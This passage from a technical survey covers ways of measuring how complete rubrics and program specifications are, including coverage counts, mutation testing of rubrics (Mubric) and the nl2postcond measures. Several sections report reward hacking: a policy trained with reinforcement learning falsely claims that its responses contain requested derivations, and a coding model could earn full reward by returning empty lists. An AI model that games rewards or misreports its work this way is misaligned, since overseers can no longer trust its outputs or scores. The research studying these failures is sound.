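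To measure how much the shortfall matters, Zhang and colleagues also asked seven language models to choose the better of two responses, first with rubrics the models had generated themselves and then with the human rubrics. Accuracy was between 46.7% and 60.4% with generated rubrics and between 73.4% and 85.3% with human ones, and each model gained 22 to 28 percentage points. On a sample of 100 pairs, human graders were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with generated ones, so weak judging by the models doesn't explain the gap. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary requests, because the benchmark deliberately contains pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface.

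Low coverage is only part of the cause. When Gemini 3 Flash used just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, it chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% when it used its own complete rubrics. Two criteria out of four to six is 33% to 50% coverage, about the same as the generated rubrics reached. The difference must come largely from the generated rubrics' other criteria, which often match nothing a person asked for and can outweigh the ones that do.

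Coverage against a human rubric also depends heavily on what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues' matching model agreed with a human on 79% of a sample of 200. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses a much looser method. It has a model rate from 0 to 10 how well one rubric as a whole expresses the concerns of another, regardless of wording or level of detail. A generic rubric could score well on that scale but fail nearly every strict match.

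Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, counts a human criterion as missed if no generated criterion reaches a chosen level of similarity to it:

$$\text{Missed@}\tau=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j s(c_i,\hat c_j)<\tau\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of human criteria *c_i*, the generated criteria are *ĉ_j*, and *s* is a similarity score from 0 to 1. One set of generated medical rubrics missed 2.4% of the physicians' criteria with τ at 0.1 and 41.2% with τ at 0.2. Measured coverage also depends on which model does the matching. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models match the same generated rubrics to expert criteria for 1,500 instructions. Coverage was 52.2% with one model and 42.1% with the other. Generating criteria as a tree, from broad to narrow, raised these figures by 5.2 and 1.8 points, less than the 10.1-point gap between the models.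 Rubric generators can only be meaningfully compared if the same matcher scores them all.

### The price of a longer rubric

Coverage is easy to raise by adding criteria. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested a system on four due-diligence tasks, in which a lawyer or analyst reviews a folder of documents before a deal. Each task had an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria. The system produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which together covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average.

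A pool of that size makes a poor reward because, if all 478 criteria have equal weight, failing one lowers the score by only 0.002. But coverage fell to 34.9% when an automatic ranking selected 60 candidates without access to the expert rubric. The limit of 60 did not cause the drop, since a selection that used the expert rubric reached the full 87.6%. The automatic ranking placed candidates higher if they resembled many others, which favoured common points over rare but important ones. Two attempts to thin out the pool with a language model also removed useful criteria.

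The same model generated the criteria and judged the matches, and no person checked its judgements, so 87.6% may be too high. The difference between the two selections is more trustworthy because both relied on the same matches. A developer who reports coverage should also report the number of criteria, because coverage for the due-diligence rubrics was 88% for the pool but 35% for the rubric that someone could use.

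In a similar comparison, *Rubricon* merged five draft rubrics for each task into one with an average of 103 criteria, which raised the correlation with expert rankings from 0.364 for a single draft to 0.402. After targeted additions and pruning, the finished rubrics had only 32 criteria but reached a higher correlation of 0.428.

### Dimensions of quality

A list of dimensions is the easiest to reuse, since one list can serve thousands of instructions. HealthBench has five: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following. Dhole tested how well these general criteria separate good responses to medical questions from bad ones. The good responses came from physicians, and a model wrote the bad ones by following rubrics for unrelated questions. Judges chose the good response more often with criteria specific to the question than with the five general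 ones, which they often marked as met by both responses, producing ties.

A rubric can cover every dimension and still miss most of what matters within each. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a bank of 1,024 criteria, of which 159 are for code. Of those 159, 118 concern formatting, because the preferences in the underlying data often depended on how a response presented its code rather than whether the code worked. Science and safety together have only 5.8% of the criteria, although most of the science criteria are labeled "critical".

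Dimensions are more useful for finding a rubric that leans too far in one direction. Mahmoud and colleagues sort criteria by whether they reward content for being present or penalise errors or other unwanted content. After training a model on rubric rewards, they had three judges rate its responses without any rubric. The responses were more complete than those from before training, but worse on every other dimension, including overall quality. Counting the criteria by dimension before training might have revealed the problem, if most of them rewarded adding content. The refund rubric has the same fault, because none of its criteria penalises an invented promise.

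### Asking experts what is missing

Experts can also look for omissions without first writing a complete rubric. In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined each of 85 rubrics, for 255 annotations in all. The rubrics came from five datasets, two written by people and three generated automatically. The experts began with free-form criticism, which GPT-5.2 used to propose a first set of categories. They then revised the categories over four rounds, until they found no new kind of failure, and ended with eight. The table gives the share of human-written and generated rubrics with each failure, and how well GPT-5.2 detected it in a separate test.

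| Failure mode | What is wrong | Human-written | Generated | Detector F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Vague terms with no objective anchor | 52.6% | 86.7% | 0.86 |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one criterion | 26.3% | 60.0% | 0.64 |
| Ungrounded | A fact to check, without the information to check it | 42.1% | 46.7% | 0.44 |
| Misaligned or rigid | Wrong objective, or needless strictness | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.75 |
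| Missing criteria | No criterion for an expected requirement | 47.4% | 36.7% | 0.69 |
| Hackable | Top score without better quality | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.00 |
| Low signal | Similar scores for responses of different quality | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.67 |
| Redundant | Two criteria for one requirement | 26.3% | 23.3% | 0.64 |

Qi and colleagues found that human-written rubrics lacked an expected criterion more often than generated ones did. This is compatible with RubricBench, where human rubrics are the standard and generated ones fall short, because Qi and colleagues looked for any gap at all, and generated rubrics tend to be broad, even if they are imprecise. The human and generated rubrics also covered different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Either way, a human rubric can't be assumed complete when it is used as the standard for judging others.

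The detectors' best F1 score, 0.86 for subjective wording, makes them look better than they are. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged rubrics that really have the failure, with recall, the share of failures flagged. If three quarters of the rubrics are subjective, a program that flags every rubric also scores 0.86. For missing criteria, GPT-5.2 scored 0.69. Qi and colleagues tried three other signals, based on how much judges disagree or how much scores vary, and these scored between 0.57 and 0.59. Flagging everything would score 0.57 if 40% of rubrics lacked a criterion, so those signals seem to detect almost no missing criteria. Qi and colleagues also chose each detector's threshold on the same 50 rubrics they used for the test, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

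The failures are weakly associated with bad verdicts. Rubrics that led a judge to disagree with human preferences had an average of 3.66 of the eight failures, compared with 3.15 for the others. The correlation is only 0.16, so counting failures is a poor way to predict which rubrics will mislead a judge.

### Splitting broad criteria

Shen and colleagues try to increase coverage without a list of requirements. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, starts with a rubric that a model writes after seeing the prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two responses satisfy a criterion, the method treats it as too broad and has the model split it into narrower ones. For example, "is polite" might become "thanks the customer" and "does not blame the customer". Filters discard new criteria that overlap with existing ones and any criterion that favours a response from a weak model, Llama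 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals.

The reasoning comes from the limit on wrong orderings in the previous section. That limit assumes that no two criteria make identical errors, and it gets tighter as the ratio of two quantities grows. The numerator is the square of the criteria's combined lean toward the better response, and the denominator is the variance of their combined errors. Coverage affects this ratio only indirectly, because a criterion for a neglected requirement can add to the numerator. For example, if a rubric has four independent criteria of equal weight, each with variance 1 and each picking the better response 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.16. A fifth criterion of the same quality raises the ratio to 0.20, while a fifth that picks the better response only 40% of the time lowers it to 0.07, which is a larger change.

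This helps to explain why GPT-4o did worse on JudgeBench with rubrics written from the prompt alone, at 42.9%, than with no rubric. Accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing suggests that some criteria favoured the worse response, since missing criteria alone should only have moved accuracy toward 50%. Ties may also have counted as errors, however. The full method reached 73.3%, 6.5 points more than rubrics written with sample responses, while the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. With equal weights instead of weights that correct for overlap, it reached 70.0%, so the criteria account for about half of that gain and the weighting for the rest.

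The method can still miss requirements because it splits criteria that already exist. Splitting "is polite", for example, would not produce "promises nothing untrue". The filter could also remove a valid requirement. If GPT-4o tends to write longer emails than Llama 3 8B, a 120-word limit favours the weaker model, so the filter would discard the limit.

### Objections to counting

A rubric can cover a requirement without enforcing it, just as a test can cover a line of code without checking the result. "Is concise" addresses the 120-word limit in the refund instruction, but a judge might well accept 146 words as concise. *RubricArmor* separates rubrics that omit an essential criterion from those with a criterion so loose that an incorrect response passes. A lenient coverage count finds only the omissions. Zhang and colleagues' strict matching rule partly solves this, because "is concise"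 and "has at most 120 words" accept different emails and so do not match. But a matcher reads only the two criteria, so it can only predict which real responses each would accept.

Qian and colleagues tested two ways of improving criteria on 750 pairs from RubricBench. Asking a model to write criteria that separate good responses from bad raised accuracy from 48.1% to 48.4%. Selecting criteria by how they scored six sample responses raised it to 49.0%, but 17.8% of the selected criteria no longer suited the task. Combining the two methods gave 49.9%. All these figures are close to chance on a hard set of pairs, so they don't show that either method works well. They suggest, though, that well-worded criteria can fail to separate real responses, and that a developer has to score some responses to find out.

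A more basic objection is that there is no agreed list of unstated requirements. Zhang and colleagues' reviewer removed criteria that lacked consensus, so the reference rubric may omit requirements that only one annotator noticed. Qi and colleagues' experts agreed about missing criteria in 87% of comparisons and disagreed in the other 13%. Expert rubrics may not even describe what experts write. *Rubricon* reports that HealthBench's human-written responses do not score highly under that benchmark's own expert rubrics.

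An imperfect list can still expose a gap. Once someone points out that the refund rubric ignores false promises, we can see that this matters without a full list of unstated requirements. Coverage is much better at showing that a rubric is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. Combining sources also improves the list. On two of the due-diligence tasks, criteria from a single call to a model covered 82.9% of the expert rubric and Karkehabadi and colleagues' larger pool covered 89.5%, but together they covered 93.4%.

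The remaining worry is that the same model may write both the rubric and the list of requirements. *Rubricon*'s coverage step works this way, with GPT-5.1 in both roles in the main experiments. A model that didn't think of truthfulness when it wrote the criteria may not think of it when it lists the requirements, so a rubric can get a perfect coverage score while omitting truthfulness. Asking the same model again doesn't solve this. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4 on RubricBench, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Using a different model may not solve it either. All seven models in that study wrote far worse rubrics than humans did, though the study doesn't establish that they overlooked the same things.

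A model finds more requirements when it searches in a new way than when it repeats the same search. Karkehabadi and colleagues had their model go through contracts one provision at a time, follow each company or person across documents, and check each stated fact against the analysis. Each new approach raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria in the old ways added at most 1.5. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has a model audit a draft rubric for partial lists, such as a criterion for only one step of a longer procedure, and then research the question from scratch so that the draft doesn't limit what it looks for. A developer can test whether such measures are enough by having people write requirements for a small sample of instructions and counting how many the model's list leaves out.

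## Mutation score: whether the rubric penalises defects put in on purpose

Writing an email that is too long and scoring it shows directly whether a judge would take points off for length, which comparing the wording of criteria cannot show. Mutation testing is a systematic version of this test. It starts with something good, damages it in one known way, and checks whether the score changes.

### Mutation testing in software

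DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward presented the idea to working programmers in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The tester runs the existing tests on every mutant. If a mutant's output differs from the original's on at least one test, the tests have killed it; otherwise, it survives.

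The shipping program from the previous section adds 5 to an order unless the total is over 50. Two tests, with totals of 60 and 20, gave it full statement and branch coverage. They do less well against these four mutants:

| Change to the program | Output for 60 | Output for 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 60 | 25 | |
| `shipping = 0` becomes `shipping = 1` | 61 | 25 | Killed |
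| `total + shipping` becomes `total - shipping` | 60 | 15 | Killed |
| `total > 50` becomes `total >= 50` | 60 | 25 | Survives |
| `total + shipping` becomes `total + abs(shipping)` | 60 | 25 | Survives |

The mutant with `>=` behaves differently from the original only when an order totals exactly 50, so the tester needs a test with that total. To write it, the tester has to work out what the shop charges for that order, and may discover that the original program is wrong.

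The `abs` mutant is a different matter. The function removes a number's minus sign, and shipping is always 0 or 5, so this mutant behaves exactly like the original and no test could ever kill it. Testers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the mutation score:

$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}-\text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The two shipping tests score 2/3, or 67%, and a third test with a total of 50 raises this to 100%.

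No algorithm can decide, for programs in general, whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) proved in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that any automatic method for producing tests that satisfy the mutation test would also provide a way to decide this. Testers can inspect the surviving mutants by hand or ignore the problem. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), in which language models write the mutants, leaves equivalent ones in the score on the assumption that they are few.

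Using tiny changes as a substitute for real bugs rests on two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that the program is already correct or close to it. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that uncover simple errors are often effective at uncovering much more complex ones too. If both hold, testers don't need to build every possible wrong program. Budd and colleagues proved versions of the coupling effect for decision tables and for a small part of LISP, but had to rely on experiments for ordinary programming languages. They also claimed less than Goodenough and Gerhart's proof of correctness, only that a program that passes the mutation test is either correct or "pathological", meaning that no competent programmer who understood the task would have written it.

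They tested their system in a "beat the system" experiment, using 11 programs with 25 known errors. A highly skilled tester who knew all the errors tried to satisfy the mutation test using only inputs that the faulty program handled correctly. The test, which used 23 mutation operators for FORTRAN, still exposed 20 of the 25 errors, while branch coverage would have exposed 8. Mutation operators change existing code, so they are less suited to revealing missing code. The test exposed 13 of the 15 errors in existing code, but only 7 of the 10 errors in which something was missing from the program.

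### Six versions of the refund email

To test a rubric, the tester takes a good response, called the reference response, and makes damaged copies of it, called mutants. The tester then scores the reference response and the mutants with the rubric. The rubric catches a mutant if the mutant scores lower than the reference response by at least a set amount. Omissions are easier to test here than in software, because a good response contains what the instruction requires and a mutation operator can remove it.

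The 59-word refund email earns full marks from its original rubric. Here are six mutants of the email, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes:

| Mutant | Criterion it fails | Score out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the store credit | Offers store credit | 80 | Caught |
| Gives the policy as 60 days | Cites the 30-day policy | 70 | Caught |
| Has a rude tone | Is polite | 80 | Caught |
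| Runs to 250 words | None | 100 | Missed |
| Promises that the credit never expires | None | 100 | Missed |
| Says "contacting us" instead of "writing to us" | None | 100 | Equivalent |

The rubric catches three of the five defective mutants, so its mutation score is 60%. If the tester also counted the harmless rewording as a sixth defect, the score would be 3/6, or 50%, and a perfect rubric could score only 83%.

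Comparing the rubric with a careful person's revealed the same two gaps earlier, but only because that person had thought of truthfulness. Mutation testing also needs someone to think of an operator that invents a promise, but one operator can serve thousands of instructions, since "add an unsupported detail" applies to an email, a recipe or a legal summary. Mutants also test whether a criterion works. If the rubric said "is concise", scoring the 250-word mutant would show whether the judge takes off points.

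The percentage depends heavily on the mix of mutants. Five more rude emails would raise the refund rubric's score from 3/5 to 8/10 without any change to the rubric. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) found that catch rates differed greatly between types of mutant when they tested model judges on class diagrams, which show the concepts in a software system and how they relate. Their 11 operators produced 547 mutants, and six combinations of model and prompt caught 82.4% of them overall. The judges caught 97.8% of the mutants that added an attribute from an unrelated subject, but only 62.3% of those with an attribute removed. The three operators that removed something had the three lowest catch rates, so omissions were again the hardest to detect. A developer should report the score for each operator, because a good average can hide poor detection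 of omissions.

### How Mubric finds and repairs gaps

*Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a rubric generator around this test. It first collects operators from real mistakes in *OpenRubrics* (2025), a dataset that gives a preferred response and a worse one for each task. For 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, a language model was told which response was preferred, compared the two, and recorded each defect in the worse one with the evidence for it.

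The model then sorted the defects by the kind of change, such as omitting or fabricating something, and by the aspect of quality affected. Defects that the same kind of edit could produce became a single operator. Under one operator, for example, a model introduces an invalid step into a response's explicit reasoning but keeps the final answer. The process produced 201 operators, including 34 for omissions, 29 for distorted form and 24 for fabrication.

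For a new task, Mubric goes through the following steps:

1. One model writes an initial rubric from the instruction alone, and another writes a reference response.
2. A model selects the operators that suit the task and applies each one separately to the reference response.
3. Another check by a model confirms that each mutant contains the intended defect and is worse than the reference response. Mubric discards the rest, which should remove most equivalent mutants.
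4. The judge scores the reference response and every mutant, giving each criterion 0 to 4 points and the whole response 0 to 100.
5. A model revises the rubric to deal with the defects it missed, by rewording a criterion, changing a weight or adding a criterion. Its instructions are to write general requirements rather than rules against one particular mutant.
6. Mubric scores the missed mutants again with the revised rubric, and keeps the revision only if it penalises them better.

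In step 4, Mubric counts a mutant as caught if

$$\Delta S\ge 8\quad\text{or}\quad \max_i \Delta s_i\ge 2$$

where Δ*S* is the fall in the overall score and Δ*s_i* is the fall on criterion *i*. The rule for single criteria is there because of dilution. If a rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight, failing one completely costs only 5 points out of 100, which is below the threshold of 8. Under the overall rule alone, such a rubric would miss every mutant that fails a single criterion, however precise the criterion.

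But the rule for single criteria is too loose for training, because the reward is the overall score. A fall of 2 points on one of 20 equal criteria counts as a catch but lowers the reward by only 2.5 points out of 100. The rule also doesn't detect dilution, because a mutant that fails a criterion outright counts as caught however little that criterion weighs. Developers who plan to train on the rubric should report how many mutants it catches under each rule.

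In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a tahini recipe. The reference response warns that burnt sesame seeds can taste bitter. The mutant instead makes the false claim that toasting prevents bitterness by removing all the natural oils from the seeds. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including the right base ingredient and clear steps, and gave both responses 100. The revised rubric added a criterion against false or misleading claims about tahini. The reference response still scored 100, while the mutant got 1 out of 4 on the new criterion and 87.5 overall. The mutant also lost a point on a revised criterion about ingredient quantities, although the mutation hadn't changed the quantities, so part of the drop may be a mistake by the judge.

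In their other two examples, the rubric needed only new wording. In one, a response estimates how many words people speak each day, and the mutant calculates 130 × 60 as 78,000 instead of 7,800. The rubric already required consistent arithmetic without major errors, but the judge gave the mutant full marks on that criterion in every run. After the revision explicitly required correct intermediate calculations, the mutant got 0 out of 4. In the other, a web page should show what a user has typed into a form, but the mutant shows the empty form again. The rubric already mentioned a result page. A coverage count would probably have passed both rubrics, because each had a criterion on the right subject. A missed mutant can therefore mean that a criterion is absent or too loose, or that the judge applied it badly, and the score alone doesn't show which.

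### Whether the repaired rubrics were better

Yang and colleagues tested Mubric on 703 tasks, each with a better and a worse response. They took 574 from Zhang and colleagues' RubricBench and 129 from the chat section of RM-Bench. A rubric was right about a pair if the better response got the higher score. They ran the tests with GPT-5.4-mini and again with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using each model both to write the rubrics and to judge the responses. Mubric was right 57.27% of the time. The best of six existing methods, MRRG, which combines criteria written from several evaluators' points of view, was right 49.78% of the time. Mubric did best in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and in seven of them its lead over the best existing method was statistically significant.

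Comparing these figures with the 50% that guessing would give is misleading, because scores can tie and papers treat ties differently. *GenRubric* (2026) counts a tie as an error when the expert rubric puts one response ahead, while *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives half credit. A rubric that orders 40 pairs correctly, orders 20 wrongly and ties on another 40 has an accuracy of 40% if ties count as errors and 60% if they get half credit.

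Yang and colleagues don't say how they count ties, but they predict that the response with the higher score wins, so a tie can't give a correct prediction and probably counts as an error. TICK's results also suggest this. Its yes/no questions easily produce ties, and it scored 33.8% in this test. When Zhang and colleagues used different models and made the judge choose one of the two responses, TICK scored between 45.2% and 50.4% on RubricBench. Mubric may therefore be considerably better than guessing, and MRRG's score of 49.78% doesn't mean that its rubrics are useless.

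Mubric's lead also comes mostly from RM-Bench, which supplied less than a fifth of the comparisons but about 60% of the additional correct answers. The percentages for each dataset imply that Mubric got 52.7% of the RM-Bench comparisons right, compared with 28.7% for MRRG. On RubricBench the gap was much smaller, 58.3% against 54.6%. RM-Bench pairs can differ in subtle ways, so a rubric with no criterion for factual accuracy could easily give both responses full marks. Mubric's repairs may have helped mainly by breaking such ties. This would matter for training too, where a tie rewards the worse response as much as the better one.

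To find out which parts of the method helped, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time, using only the Gemini model:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full Mubric | 51.78% |
| Initial rubric without repair | 47.94% |
| One general revision, without mutants | 45.38% |
| Repair with operators invented for each task | 44.24% |

Repair added 3.84 percentage points, or 27 more correct pairs out of 703. MRRG scored about 45.4% with the same model, so Mubric's initial rubrics were ahead of it before any mutation testing. Roughly 60% of Mubric's lead over MRRG with this model comes from the repair, and the rest from how it writes or scores the initial rubric.

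The lowest figure in the table comes from a version in which a model invented the operators from the task description and the reference response, instead of using the 201 collected from real mistakes. The rest of the procedure was the same, but the repaired rubrics did worse than unrepaired ones. Gunjal and colleagues' experiments with pitfall criteria had already suggested that models are poor at guessing which mistakes matter. Presumably, criteria that guard against unlikely mistakes can raise a rubric's mutation score while making the rubric worse. Whether mutants resemble the errors that models really make is therefore as important as how many the rubric catches.

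The choice of thresholds made little difference to accuracy. On the 129 RM-Bench tasks, six of seven settings gave 42.64% and the strictest rule for single criteria gave 41.86%, a difference of one pair. The mutation score is more sensitive to the threshold, so it is hard to interpret without it. If the refund rubric had to lower the overall score by 25 points to catch a mutant, it would catch only the email with the wrong policy, and its mutation score under the overall rule would fall from 60% to 20%.

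All these results concern choosing between finished responses. Yang and colleagues didn't train a policy on the repaired rubrics, so their experiments cannot show whether a higher mutation score leads to better training.

### How to get a fair score

Mubric tests each repair on the same mutants that prompted it to decide whether to keep it. This is a sensible way to reject useless repairs, but it would be a poor way to measure the finished rubric. Suppose a developer repairs the refund rubric by adding "has at most 120 words", with a weight of 2, and "promises nothing untrue", with a weight of 3. The rubric now catches all five defective mutants and scores 100%. A new mutant might include the false claim that the law forbids refunds after 30 days. That claim isn't a promise, so the second new criterion may well let it through.

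A fair score needs mutants that weren't used to repair the rubric. Setting aside whole operators is safer than setting aside individual mutants, because two mutants from one operator can be nearly the same. The developer should also rescore the mutants that the old rubric caught, since Mubric's retest covers only the ones the old rubric missed. For example, the repaired refund rubric deducts 13.3 points for leaving out the store credit, while the old one deducted 20.

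Harmless mutants are useful as a control, even though they don't belong in the score. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 2,400 altered answers, of which 516 contained changes that should not affect the grade. When GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, graded answers and explained its grades without a rubric, its score changed for 43% of the long answers with a defect and 29% of the harmless alterations. With a general grading rubric, the figures fell to 15% and 4%, so the grader missed more defects but raised far fewer false alarms. This may be partly because the rubric used a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small penalty.

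Mubric's detection rule can produce false alarms of this kind. When a mutant seems to have escaped, the judge scores it three more times and the majority decides, but Mubric doesn't recheck apparent catches. If each of 20 criteria had a 2% chance of losing two points by accident, about a third of harmless mutants would count as caught. Scoring some harmless rewordings under the same rule would show how much of a mutation score is noise. A related problem is that a judge that reports many faults will sometimes name the planted defect by chance. In tests by Delcourt and colleagues, GPT-5-mini caught 86.6% of the mutants, but only 35.5% of the faults it reported in diagrams without planted defects were real.

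To find criteria that are too strict about content, the tester needs good responses that break them, because harmless rewordings don't reveal this fault. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Mubric, generates high-quality responses that violate a proposed criterion, edits them to satisfy it, and compares the two versions. If the edit doesn't improve the response, the criterion is probably unnecessary. For example, a rubric might require the refund email to open with an apology, but adding one to a good email may not make it any better.

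The check on the mutants is another weak point. If the checking model misses an invented promise, it discards that mutant, and the mutation score rises because the test has lost its hardest case. Doddapaneni and colleagues had people sort the altered answers into valid, invalid and harmless ones, which is slower but doesn't depend on what a model misses. People also find this difficult. When Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants, they found that 10 had done little damage. Their expert annotators initially agreed in only 65% of cases on whether faults reported by the judges were real. Whether a changed text is equivalent to the original is a matter of opinion in borderline cases, and the assumption in software that equivalent mutants are rare may not hold for text.

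The reference response also limits what the test can find, because an omission operator can remove only what the response contains. If the reference plan for a walking tour for elderly visitors leaves out rest breaks, no omission mutant will test whether the rubric requires them, and the rubric can score 100% without mentioning them.

### Whether the two assumptions hold for rubrics

Mutation testing in software assumes that faulty programs are close to correct ones. Before training, a capable model's faulty responses may be similarly close to good ones. Mubric's operators come from defects in real answers, but each mutant has only one defect, and a poor answer often has several.

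Training undermines this assumption. In one experiment in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation that the user had requested. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 4,096 of its responses had an average score of 0.83. When the researchers regraded the 3,082 responses that contained such claims, the average for the whole set fell to 0.42. The judge was partly at fault because it accepted the claims. But a response that claims to include a derivation and doesn't is very different from a good response with one small mistake. In Budd and colleagues' terms it is pathological, and passing the mutation test doesn't guarantee that a rubric will penalise pathological responses.

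A developer could write an operator for this failure, such as "replace the derivation with a statement that the derivation is complete", but it is hard to think of one before training. Mubric's operators come from ordinary pairs of responses, which presumably contain few of the tricks a policy learns when trained on a rubric. Mutation scores may therefore be a better guide early in a training run than later. This would fit the results in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where training on a fixed rubric first improved responses to unfamiliar kinds of task and then made them worse, but nobody seems to have tested the connection.

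The coupling effect partly carries over. The five defective refund emails can be combined in ten pairs, such as a rude email that also runs to 250 words. The original rubric catches nine of the ten, because any pair that includes a caught defect loses at least 20 points. It misses only the pair that combines excessive length with an invented promise, as the 146-word email in the first section did. Its score on random pairs would therefore be 90%, compared with 60% on single defects. But a policy in training doesn't choose pairs at random. The nine caught pairs lose reward, so training steers the policy away from them but not from the one the rubric misses.

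Coupling can also fail when the rubric catches every defect, because a response can make up the lost points elsewhere. Mubric's procedure tends to hide this because a good reference response starts at or near full marks, so its mutants have almost nothing to gain. Real responses usually start lower. Under the repaired refund rubric, an honest email that is curt and forgets the store credit scores 11/15, while a polite one that offers the credit but invents a promise about it scores 12/15. The rubric penalises the false promise by 20 points out of 100, easily enough to count as a catch, but the update would still favour the dishonest email over the honest one.

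Neither Mubric nor Delcourt and colleagues' study tests combined defects, since both put one defect in each mutant. A developer could extend the test with little extra work by starting from mediocre responses as well as good ones. A model would add to each mutant whatever the other criteria reward, such as extra courtesy or an offer of credit, and the developer would compare the result with an honest but plain response. If the mutant scores higher, the weights need review, even though the rubric has a criterion for the defect and the judge applied it correctly.

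## The same test applied to program specifications written from plain language

A rubric's mutation score is hard to check because people can disagree about whether a changed email is worse. Researchers have run nearly the same test on program specifications, where a computer can determine most of the answers. A language model reads a description of a function, a piece of a program that turns inputs into an output. It then writes a postcondition, a formal statement that every output must satisfy. For a function that sorts a list, a postcondition might require each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it.

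A postcondition resembles a rubric more than a test suite does. A software test usually gives one input and the expected output. A postcondition, like a rubric criterion, describes what an acceptable output looks like without supplying one, so it applies to programs nobody has written yet. A postcondition can also be true but too weak. The sorting postcondition holds for every sorted list, including an empty one, so a program that deletes all the numbers would pass.

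### Correctness and completeness

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, named this task nl2postcond and defined two measures for it. A postcondition is correct if it raises no false alarm: a reference program, which is known to work, satisfies it on every test input. Its completeness is the share of wrong programs that it rejects:

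$$\text{completeness}=\frac{|\{c\in M:\ \text{the postcondition is false for } (i,c(i)) \text{ for some } i\in T\}|}{|M|}$$

Here *M* is the set of mutants, *T* is the set of test inputs, and *c*(*i*) is the output of mutant *c* for input *i*. For a rubric, correctness corresponds to acceptance, and completeness corresponds to rejection. The postcondition "true" is always correct and has a completeness of 0. The postcondition "false" would reject every mutant, so the researchers calculate completeness only for correct postconditions.

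Most of their mutants are faulty solutions written by GPT-3.5, not small edits of the reference program. For each of 164 Python problems, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions and kept those that failed at least one test. This left few mutants for some problems, so they asked for 200 more solutions with a deliberate error. They then kept only one program from each group that failed the same tests, which left a median of 55 mutants per problem.

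The accidental errors were harder to catch than the planted ones. GPT-4's correct postconditions rejected 81% of the accidental mutants on average and 85% of all mutants. When the prompt asked for simpler postconditions, these figures were 40% and 52%. Tests that use only planted errors, including rubric tests, may therefore give scores that are too high.

The simpler prompt also shows why both measures are necessary. It raised the share of correct postconditions from 63% to 77%, so a developer who looked only at correctness would have chosen it, even though its postconditions caught far fewer errors. Of 900 postconditions written with the simpler prompt, 47% included a check of the output's type, such as whether it was a whole number. These checks rejected only 27% of mutants on average. Checking that the output equalled a calculated value rejected 89%, but only 17.5% of postconditions did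 this. In a rubric, the equivalent of a type check would be "the response is an email".

### A strong specification that scores 0.6

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, simplified the test by changing outputs instead of programs. The tester takes an input and its correct output, alters the output, and uses a verifier (software that proves statements about programs) to check whether the specification still holds. This also works for specifications that a computer can't check just by running the program.

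One of Lahiri's examples is a function that finds the elements two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions: every element of the result must be in both lists, and none may appear twice in the result. Reviewers gave it their highest label, "strong". For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right result is [4, 5]. The table shows three altered results that Lahiri discusses ([6], [4] and [5]) and two invented ones.

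| Result | All elements in both lists? | No repeats? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] (right) | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| [6] | No | Yes | Rejected |
| [4, 5, 9] | No | Yes | Rejected |
| [4, 4, 5] | Yes | No | Rejected |
| [4] | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| [5] | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

The specification rejects three of the five wrong results, so its completeness is 3/5, which matches the 0.6 that Lahiri reports. It excludes elements that aren't in both lists but doesn't require the result to include every element that is. Changing "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" to "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists" fixes this. Without that change, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification for every input, so a coding model rewarded for satisfying it could earn full reward with that program.

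Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. At least two other specifications labelled strong had gaps. For a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, the specification required only that the result be no smaller than any of the differences, so an answer of a million would usually pass. The correctness check also exposed errors in the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25, which made a good specification look wrong.

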